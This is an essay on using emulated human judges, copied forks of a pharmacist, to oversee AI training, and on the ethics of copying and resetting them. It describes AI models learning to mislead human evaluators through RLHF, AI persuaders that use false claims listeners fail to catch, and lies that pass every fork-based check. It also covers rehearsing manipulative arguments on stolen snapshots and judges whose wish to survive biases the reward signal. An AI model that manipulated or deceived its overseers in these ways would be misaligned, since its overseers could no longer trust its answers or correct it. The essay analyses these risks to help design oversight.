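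The scheme relies on three signs that a judge's values have drifted. The more-informed copy may want something that plainly contradicts what the original said. A less-informed copy, given a short but faithful summary of the more-informed copy's view, may be confident that it breaks a rule she never wanted to break. Or the copies' conclusions may depend on something they think should be irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

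An institution that finds such signs and can't explain them may refuse to engage with the troublesome argument. It picks an option that is safe but not the best, and trains weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from its judges. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even values that would not hold up under reflection could stay stable in this way, because nobody would be allowed to reflect. They don't recommend this, and wrote about it partly because of the danger that someone might do it.

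### A case about rare side effects

An invented case shows what the scheme can catch. The medicines AI proposes to stop mentioning side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 10,000, unless the patient asks. Dagny's eight o'clock snapshot is the judge, and there are three pieces of evidence. A trial found that patients given the full list of side effects were more likely to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets. A widow describes how her husband read the list, threw his tablets away and died of a stroke. An ethicist objects that patients who later discover the omission will stop trusting the AI.

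Three items have six possible orders, so the operators start 60 forks, ten for each order.

| First | Second | Third | Forks who approve, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Widow | Objection | 5 |
| Trial | Objection | Widow | 4 |
| Widow | Trial | Objection | 9 |
| Widow | Objection | Trial | 9 |
| Objection | Trial | Widow | 3 |
| Objection | Widow | Trial | 4 |

In a plain vote, the forks approve the proposal by 34 to 26. But 18 of the 20 forks who heard the widow first approved it, against 16 of the 40 who heard something else first. Dagny would say beforehand that the order shouldn't matter, so by her own standards something has gone wrong. If the AI had prepared the briefing for a single Dagny, it would have had good reason to open with the widow. Ten items could be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but a few hundred random orders would be enough to show whether any one item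 had this much influence when heard first.

The operators then start a fresh Dagny who has read none of the evidence, and tell her what most of the others approved. She is appalled if they say the AI will hide some known risks from patients, but finds the plan sensible if they say it will describe the common risks and give the full list to anyone who asks. Both summaries are accurate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed judge reject a decision, but a good enough search would find one for almost any decision. For example, an accurate account of vaccination could mention only that nurses inject healthy babies with pieces of a germ. The fresh Dagny's objection is a reason to re-examine the proposal, but it shouldn't be a veto.

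Some manipulation would pass every test described so far. If the trial found 3% more patients giving up their tablets and the AI reported 30%, all 60 forks would read the false figure. Neither changing the order nor holding a vote would reveal it, and the fresh Dagny knows even less than the forks do. The scheme is good at finding a judge's inconsistencies, but a lie that affects every copy in the same way doesn't create any. To catch it, someone has to read the original trial report.

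### When a changed mind is a corrupted one

After seeing the table, the operators might remove the widow's story as a distortion and keep the trial figures, but the story may also have helped Dagny understand what the figures meant. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. On his account, a vivid story can be part of being fully informed. It would then be fairer to keep the widow's story and add an equally vivid one from a patient who suffered a rare side effect that nobody had mentioned to him.

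Philosophers have argued ever since about whether being "fully informed" would lead a person to a single verdict. David Sobel objected in 1994 that a person may have to live a certain life to know what it is like, and that each life she tries will affect how she sees the next. He considered letting her live one life, forget it, live another, and finally remember them all, but doubted that anyone should trust her reaction to recalling so much at once. In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that no single person could appreciate every possible life, because the temperament needed to appreciate some lives prevents a person from appreciating others.

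Forks could carry out most of Sobel's procedure. Fifty forks of Dagny could each spend a year differently, and because they all started from the same morning, none would need to forget anything. But nobody knows how to merge fifty emulations into one, so some Dagny would have to read fifty reports, and Sobel thought such reports might not be enough. Rosati's objection also applies, because a fork who comes to love life in a monastery may have become someone who can no longer see the appeal of a busy pharmacy.

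The order of the arguments might affect the forks' views however much they learned. If the forks who met the widow first still disagreed with the others after a year of study, there might be no fact about which group had reached Dagny's real view. Asking what she would say on reflection wouldn't help, since each group would have reflected and would endorse how it reached its view.

One test that avoids some of these difficulties is whether the same method would have persuaded her of the opposite. Operators with forks can run it by having the AI argue for some plans they know are good and some they know are bad, each to a different set of forks. If the forks approve 80% of both kinds, her approval is no evidence that a plan is good. If they approve 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, a plan that had an even chance of being good before the AI spoke has a 75% chance once she approves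 it, because she approves good plans three times as often as bad ones. The test doesn't work for every kind of value. Dagny's loyalty to pharmacy would fail it, since she would have felt the same about teaching if she had trained for that, though few people would say her training corrupted her.

The operators also need plans whose merits they already know. They have plenty when Dagny is comparing answers about ibuprofen, because the truth there doesn't depend on what she thinks. But they have none for the question Christiano wanted to put to a person with centuries to think, so the test can't distinguish learning from corruption in that case. Keeping such questions away from the judge would protect her from the exploitative arguments Dai worried about, but it would also stop her from improving her views.

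### Rehearsing on a snapshot

Everything so far assumes that the operators are the only people with the snapshot. A thief could use it to find an argument that works on her. If each argument has a chance p of persuading her, the chance that at least one of k arguments works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

assuming the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one argument persuades her | Arguments needed for a 99% chance that at least one does |
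|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

In the third row, a thief with 1,000 forks of the emulated pharmacist, running at normal speed, could get through 4,603 three-hour conversations in about 15 hours. He would repeat any conversation that worked on another fifty forks to check that it wasn't luck. With a biological pharmacist, he would get one attempt, perhaps two.

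The winning argument would then work on the official Dagny too, since she starts from the same snapshot. Shulman's joint inspection team faced the same danger. Restarting the judge from the snapshot each time makes this worse, because she forgets the argument and can fall for it again. A judge who kept her memories would eventually learn, but the AI could also change her gradually through those memories. Operators could compromise by letting her read an account of each deception they discover and then taking a new snapshot, which they would have to test again.

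Snapshots are only as safe as the computers that store them. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger of emulation depends strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing power, but expect it to destabilise international politics if thieves can easily take that power. Sharing methods and software would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but possibly more dangerous if they are deeply insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour sharing, because they see some reason to think that computers can be made secure. Publishing a working overseer's snapshot is different from sharing methods and software, because it would let anyone practise manipulating that overseer.

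In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, most emulations fear having their minds stolen because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), a philosophical paper on emulated minds, argues that addressing such vulnerability depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics. That seems right for overseers, since Dagny can't stop a thief from starting a copy of her on her own.

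The AI in training doesn't need to steal anything, because training already lets it try thousands of answers on the judge or her reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this with biological judges and models that are now old. Training on an imperfect stand-in for human approval taught a language model to convince people even when it was wrong. The researchers also trained a model only on whether its answers were correct, or whether its programs passed every test. Its accuracy rose, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers increased much less than it did with the stand-in. On the question-answering task, the model's explanations weren't very convincing, and people often said they were unsure. On the programming task, people became more confident and better at knowing when to be confident.

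Emulated judges would change little about the risk of manipulation, because the AI would still be learning what Dagny approves of. Where developers can check answers directly, they should reward correctness instead of the judge's approval.

### What AI persuaders can already do

The third and fourth rows of the table may be too cautious. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something harmless, as the second fork in the dose experiment does with gardening.

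The human persuaders included 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

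Most of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. An AI that reported 30% where a trial found 3% would probably not have raised much suspicion.

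These experiments measured changes in opinion, which are not always manipulation, since some people may have changed their minds because of true information. They also provide little evidence about rehearsal, because no persuader could try several arguments on the same person. The closest test was a coaching programme in which 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI, reading their old transcripts with a score for how far each conversation had moved the listener, and seeing what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance. But they were learning to persuade strangers in general, whereas a thief with a snapshot of a judge only has to persuade that judge and can rehearse on copies as often as he likes.

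When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reset would remove the effect at once, but neither fading nor a reset protects a judgement that Dagny gives at the end of the conversation and that is then used in training.

Emulation might offer better protection by giving the judge more time to think. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that long, rapid messages leave people less chance to think of objections. The operators could run a fork of Dagny fast enough to spend an evening thinking about each message while the AI waits a few seconds, or they could limit the AI to human speed. Limiting the AI's speed takes little effort and works just as well with a biological pharmacist.

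### Detection against exposure

Even if thieves have the same snapshot as the operators, the operators can still detect manipulation. An argument that has worked through a thousand rehearsals persuades nearly every fork who hears it, so forks who heard it differ from forks who didn't by enough to notice with ten pairs. The operators don't have to read the argument to detect it. If 18 of 20 forks approved after one briefing and 16 of 40 approved after others, a statistician can tell from the counts alone that something odd is going on.

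The statistician can't tell whether the argument was a trick or an unusually good point, because both would produce the same numbers. Somebody then has to read the argument, which exposes them to it too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that testers might drift by taking in the same information as the copy they are testing. They suggest that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm, and that the institution could then reset everyone involved. If an argument has an independent 70% chance of capturing each tester, it captures all ten in a group only about 3% of the time. But ten forks of Dagny aren't independent, so the testers should be other people, whom the thief has had no chance to practise on.

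The same applies to the judges. Consider a panel of five who decide by majority, and an argument that would persuade any one of them 20% of the time without rehearsal. If the judges are five independent people, the argument wins about 6% of the time. If a thief has one judge's snapshot and has found an argument that always works on her, he still needs two of the other four, and wins about 18% of the time. If all five are forks of that judge, he always wins.

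Operators can also make the thief's practice less useful. They can encrypt the snapshots so that several people must agree before anyone can start one, and log every start. They can keep a few judges whom the AI never meets during training, and use them only for decisions that matter. They can also choose the judges for each case at random after the AI has committed itself to its argument. These precautions cost less than emulating anyone, and the reserve judges and random selection also work with biological judges, whom nobody can copy. A laboratory that already had emulated overseers would gain a good deal from fork comparisons, especially by finding out which irrelevant details affect its judges. A laboratory that wanted only to make its judges hard to manipulate would do better, for now, with a changing group of biological ones.

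## Is it acceptable to copy, reset and test emulated people?

After the 314 forks of Dagny in the drug-dose trial give their judgements, the operators have 314 people on their computers, whom they can delete, store or keep running. Salamon thought moral objections might prevent repeated testing, and philosophers have since worked out what those objections are.

### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, set out the problem through Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers' brains. Averaging the scans produces a mind with no coherent beliefs, and Emma needs the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error before she can think like a healthy adult.

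The company then tests whether her goals are safe. It puts her in virtual situations that she believes are real, often letting her think that she has escaped and can copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, the engineers erase the memory, adjust her and test her again. They also regularly erase her memory when she behaves well, so that she can't form plans against them. For each job, they roll her back to whichever earlier state does it best, as Shulman had proposed for emulated workers. For office work, the best state is usually one where she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. Before the full release, copies of her go through about ten billion subjective years of further tests.

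Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in the company's treatment of Emma: it creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts without her knowledge, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of, because her mind has a history unlike any human's. Bradley and Saad claim that a developer would have to avoid or justify every one of these wrongs, not that aligning such a mind decently is impossible.

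Some theories of consciousness imply that no computer could be conscious, in which case Emma probably suffers nothing. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to put the chance that she is conscious and has interests at 50% or more. They think it is unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a person's below 1%. For the ten million forks of Dagny who would judge a billion answers, a 1% chance is equivalent to 100,000 people on average, though in fact either all the forks would matter that much or none would. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If so, a fork who exactly repeats another's morning matters just as much as the other, even though the repetition adds no information.

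Dagny's situation is better than Emma's in one important way. Much of Emma's treatment comes from the company forcing values onto her, whereas operators want Dagny as an overseer for the values she already has. The remaining ethical concerns about Dagny's treatment depend on the method.

| Method | Wrongs it risks most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the judge | Creation, destruction, exploitation | Operators start people for one shift and then have no further use for them |
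| Using recorded brain states as a training signal | Surveillance, and brainwashing if operators edit her | The log contains everything she thought, including what had nothing to do with work |
| Experimenting on overseers whom operators can restore | Deception, suffering, destruction | Some tests work only if she believes they are real |

All three also confine her to the laboratory's computers, and regular resets stunt her because she never gets to learn from her work.

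### Is the end of a fork a death?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that most emulated people will be temporary copies and will mostly be comfortable with it. A worker would make a copy, called a spur, who starts in the morning, does one task that often takes an hour, and ends or retires by evening. Hanson expects emulated people to see a spur's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, not as a death.

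Hanson's forecast is about people selected by a harsh market. He expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people, and someone who thought that ending a copy every afternoon meant killing a person would probably not be among them. So he could be right about what emulated people will believe even if the belief is false. The forecast also doesn't cover the first emulated overseers, who wouldn't come from such a market.

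For short tasks, the comparison with forgetting is still a good one. Some sedatives leave a patient awake during a procedure but unable to remember it, and nobody thinks the patient died. A fork who compares answers for 100 minutes and then stops has lost about as much as that patient. The comparison gets worse the longer the fork lives, because she has more of a life of her own to lose. After a week with the drug trials she may have changed her mind about the painkiller, and after a year in a monastery she may have friends there and no wish to be a pharmacist.

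The comparison with the patient also requires that some version of the person continue. The patient goes home and lives for decades with one hour missing. If operators reset Dagny at six every evening and keep no other version running, no version of her continues past that hour. Similarly, if an institution stores emulated judges and starts them afresh for every case, no version of them continues past a single case. An easy remedy is to let one Dagny live without resets, with evenings and holidays, and to treat the forks as hours that she doesn't remember.

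### Agreeing on behalf of a fork

Dagny could agree to all this beforehand, and her agreement would count for more than Emma's. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma cannot consent to the process that first makes her able to consent, and that any consent she gives afterwards is partly the company's product. Dagny was an adult with her own values when she left her brain to the laboratory, and the emulation can confirm or withdraw the agreement in her first conversation.

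Each copy remembers agreeing to be copied, but that may not be enough to make copying acceptable. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes someone who orders a temporary copy of herself to help finish a report, then goes to sleep. She wakes in a hotel room and learns on a video call that she is the copy. She protests that she had wanted to make a copy, not to be one. The original answers that tonight will be like any other night, except that whoever wakes tomorrow will remember a different version of today. The copy still suspects that this is dying. Karnofsky made his character careless on purpose, and expects that most people would think this argument through before deciding.

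Emulated people who agree to be tested would also need to understand their odds of waking up as a fork. If Dagny agrees to a test with 300 forks, she may picture herself as the one who carries on afterwards. But 301 people will remember agreeing, and 300 of them will be forks. If she would refuse if she knew she was about to wake up as a fork, her agreement isn't informed.

Volunteers in medical research can normally leave a study at any time. The equivalent for a fork is the right to refuse to end. Karnofsky's copy is eventually given this right. She can do the work and "wake up as the original", do the work and retire at a slow speed, or stay at normal speed as a kind of identical twin, but then neither woman may make a temporary copy again. Operators who offered the third option could measure whether forks still consent to ending. They might start with twenty forks, and if two chose to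 stay, they should expect about 31 of the 314 in the drug-dose trial to do the same. Dagny would also learn something about herself before agreeing to more forks.

A person can consent to a fork's existence and initial work, because the two want the same things at the moment of forking. But she can't reasonably give up the fork's right to change her mind. People do bind their later selves, for example by asking friends to take their car keys before a party, but mostly for their own later benefit. Here the fork would bear the whole burden, and the laboratory and Dagny would benefit.

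It isn't clear that paying Dagny makes up for this. Bradley and Saad argue that compensation usually fails to cancel a wrong, and that compensating one person can't cancel a wrong done to another, just as a thief doesn't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger. If the fork is still Dagny, the payment goes to the right person, and she loses an hour when the fork ends. If the fork is someone else, Dagny has accepted payment for another person's death. The appeals to consent, payment and the comparison with forgetting are all much stronger if the fork is still Dagny, and philosophers have not settled whether she is.

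Even sincere consent may be a poor safeguard. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it without that consent, but that consent won't reliably protect such minds. Someone may have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant person may copy herself into a huge underclass because employers want that compliance. If one pharmacist in a thousand would agree to anything, a laboratory that can copy people could find her and copy her as many times as it needs.

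### Tests that work only in secret

Most of the manipulation experiments don't require lies. Operators can tell Dagny that forks will read the same evidence in different orders, and not tell each fork which order the others got. The staged bribes do require deception, because operators learn little from them if she knows they are staged.

She could still consent in general terms. Hanson expects emulated people to agree that others may sometimes place them in simulations that they can't tell from reality at the time. He adds that anyone in an unusual situation will then suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. This suspicion weakens the bribe tests less than it seemed to, because Dagny will also have it at work. If real bribes look like staged ones, her test record is a fair guide to her behaviour at work, and the suspicion helps keep her honest there. Her record is no guide to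 how she would respond to a bribe that the operators can't imitate, such as one that her brother delivers along with a memory only the two of them share.

Emma's company tests her under betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive them. Dagny's operators might tell a fork that her brother has died, to find out whether grief makes her approve careless answers. Her general agreement that they may sometimes mislead her at work doesn't cover this. If they explicitly asked for permission, she would have reason to doubt the news when he really died. A sensible agreement would allow lies about patients and bribes but not about her family.

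Nobody can withdraw from a test she doesn't know about, so she must be able to withdraw afterwards. When the test ends, the operators would tell each fork the truth and let her choose whether to end or keep running. They couldn't use that fork for further secret tests, but they could still use the snapshot. Under these conditions, consent remains valid even though the operators hide which situations are real. Deleting the fork without ever telling her would invalidate it.

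Tests that edit Dagny need a further safeguard. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind could observe the effects of a modification and approve or veto it. If operators suppressed one fork's memory of her brother's reaction, they could show the result to a copy of Dagny saved before the change. That copy is also a fork, and the operators will have to decide what happens to her too.

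### Storage and slow retirement

Operators could store forks instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend this for the most advanced current AI systems, preferably by saving the full state of each instance when it stops, and suggest that about 0.1% of a system's running budget might be reasonable to spend on it. If saving every state costs too much, developers can keep what they need to recreate each state exactly, such as the starting state, the random numbers and all the system's inputs.

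For Dagny the second option would take far less storage. Suppose a snapshot takes 100 terabytes, or about one byte for each connection between neurons on a low estimate. Storing ten million forks in full would take a billion terabytes. But a fork who reads answers for 100 minutes differs from the snapshot only because of what she read and the random numbers used in her run, which might fit in a megabyte. All ten million would need about ten terabytes plus the snapshot. However, bringing a fork back would mean running her whole shift again. If two runs contain twice the experience, reviving a fork who suffered would mean making her suffer again, so operators should keep the full end state of any such fork.

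Bradley and Saad doubt that storage solves much. It lowers the risk of wrongly destroying people but means wrongly creating more of them, and they see no guarantee against someone eventually destroying the stored copies. A fork whom nobody restarts is no better off than a deleted one, so storing her amounts to a promise to run her later. Bostrom and Shulman see a use for such promises with early AI systems, because developers could restrict a possibly dangerous AI now and compensate it once the danger had passed.

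A fork could instead retire at once and live very slowly. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that this would make some people comfortable with temporary copying, since slow running is cheap. According to *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. A retiree at one-thousandth of human speed therefore costs about a thousandth as much per calendar year as one at human speed, but each year she experiences costs about the same and takes a thousand calendar years. Hanson notes that slow retirees depend on their civilisation staying stable. If the computers last for a century, this retiree experiences about five weeks.

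The cost of running retirees would also grow over time. Ten million retirees at that speed use as much computing as 10,000 people at full speed. If operators ran one shift of ten million forks every day, after about ten weeks the retirees would cost as much as the workers.

### Judges with something to lose

A fork of Dagny who expects to end at six o'clock has interests that the continuing Dagny lacks. She may report that the analysis needs another day so that she can keep running. The threat of punishment after six can't deter her, because she won't exist then. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar problem for legal systems that rely on individuals' fear of punishment. She also has little reason to protect her reputation for careful work.

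Training could then amplify her interest in surviving. Suppose a few of the AI's answers about ibuprofen mention in passing that overseers deserve longer lives. Forks who are about to end may rate these answers slightly higher, and the reward model would then learn to reward such remarks. This could happen without any fork being dishonest, and averaging their ratings wouldn't remove a bias they all share.

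Emulating only people who don't mind being deleted would create a different bias, because they may also have unusual views about death, self-sacrifice and how much a single life matters. People would most want an AI's values to be ordinary on these questions, and a pharmacist's judgements about risky drugs already depend on such views.

The operators could avoid both problems by letting each fork believe that she is the continuing Dagny. But this would be the same trick as Emma's nap and holiday, and it would remove the consent that made forking defensible. It would also work only until Dagny learned of the policy, because every later snapshot would then wake up unsure whether she was the continuing Dagny.

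A fork, or copy of an emulated person, has much less to gain from judging dishonestly if she is certain of a decent life whatever she decides. Good treatment would therefore make each judgement more trustworthy, but operators could fund fewer judgements. Operators could test how much treatment affects judgement without deleting anyone. They would give some forks retirement at a slow running speed and others a full life, tell each fork honestly which she will get, and compare their verdicts.

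### What strict protection would leave

Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* sketches fairly strict rules under which digital people are legal persons and nobody's property. Each starts with a prepaid contract to run her until at least 100 years after the birth of the person she was copied from. Operators must fully inform her about her situation and can't significantly change her surroundings without her consent. Anyone who copies herself must give the copy the same guarantees, and the copy has no obligations to her.

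Bostrom and Shulman would also regulate copying. They argue that mass copying could overwhelm elections and any universal income, and that firms might create minds whose lives aren't good enough. Bradley and Saad's proposals include a tax calculated by multiplying how far a system shows signs of moral status by how badly its owners would be treating it if it had that status.

The prepaid contract would make mass copying from fresh snapshots too expensive. If Dagny died at 52 and the laboratory ran her at once, every fork would be entitled to 48 years of computing. Ten million forks would need 480 million years of computing to do 1,900 years of work. A milder rule that lets a fork keep running if she asks would also be expensive, since the computing bill would double once 40 of the ten million kept running.

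The laboratory could instead get a billion judgements from 830 Dagnys who each judge full-time for ten years. Running them for their whole lives would take about 40,000 years of computing, 21 times as much as the fresh forks need for the work alone. Some could pay part of their own costs by working elsewhere afterwards. But they would get tired, learn and become less alike, and any of them could resign, so the laboratory would have something like an ordinary staff of very similar people.

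Large experiments would fare no better under the prepaid contract. Testing one conversation on 314 forks would require about 15,000 years of computing, whereas 784 biological pharmacists could each give up an afternoon. If operators could afford only 20 forks for the bribe tests instead of 300, and all 20 refused, they could be 95% confident only that Dagny would take fewer than about 14% of such bribes, rather than fewer than 1%. Small experiments on one judge's worst weaknesses might still be worth the cost. If forks had only the right to stay, most experiments could continue, and their cost would depend on how many forks stayed.

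Operators might answer that an AI catastrophe would be much worse than any of this. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of such arguments, because people have often used them to justify atrocities against outsiders, and a company that cuts corners for fear of its rivals gives them the same excuse. The catastrophe argument is especially weak when biological judges could do the same job. Using AI judges doesn't clearly avoid the moral problem, since Bradley and Saad apply their argument to advanced near-future AI systems. They note that a mind less like ours is less likely to matter morally, but that it is also harder to tell what would harm it.

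Recording brain states would be the method least affected by limits on copying and resetting people. One Dagny who agreed to it could supply 200 hours of recordings in five ordinary working weeks, and nobody would have to deceive or delete her. She could also replace the two forks who judge the same answer, one before and one after a week of study, by judging it both times herself, although her first judgement might influence her second. Her recordings would need as much protection as a snapshot, because a log of every neuron, combined with a map of her connections, would probably be enough for a thief to start her again.
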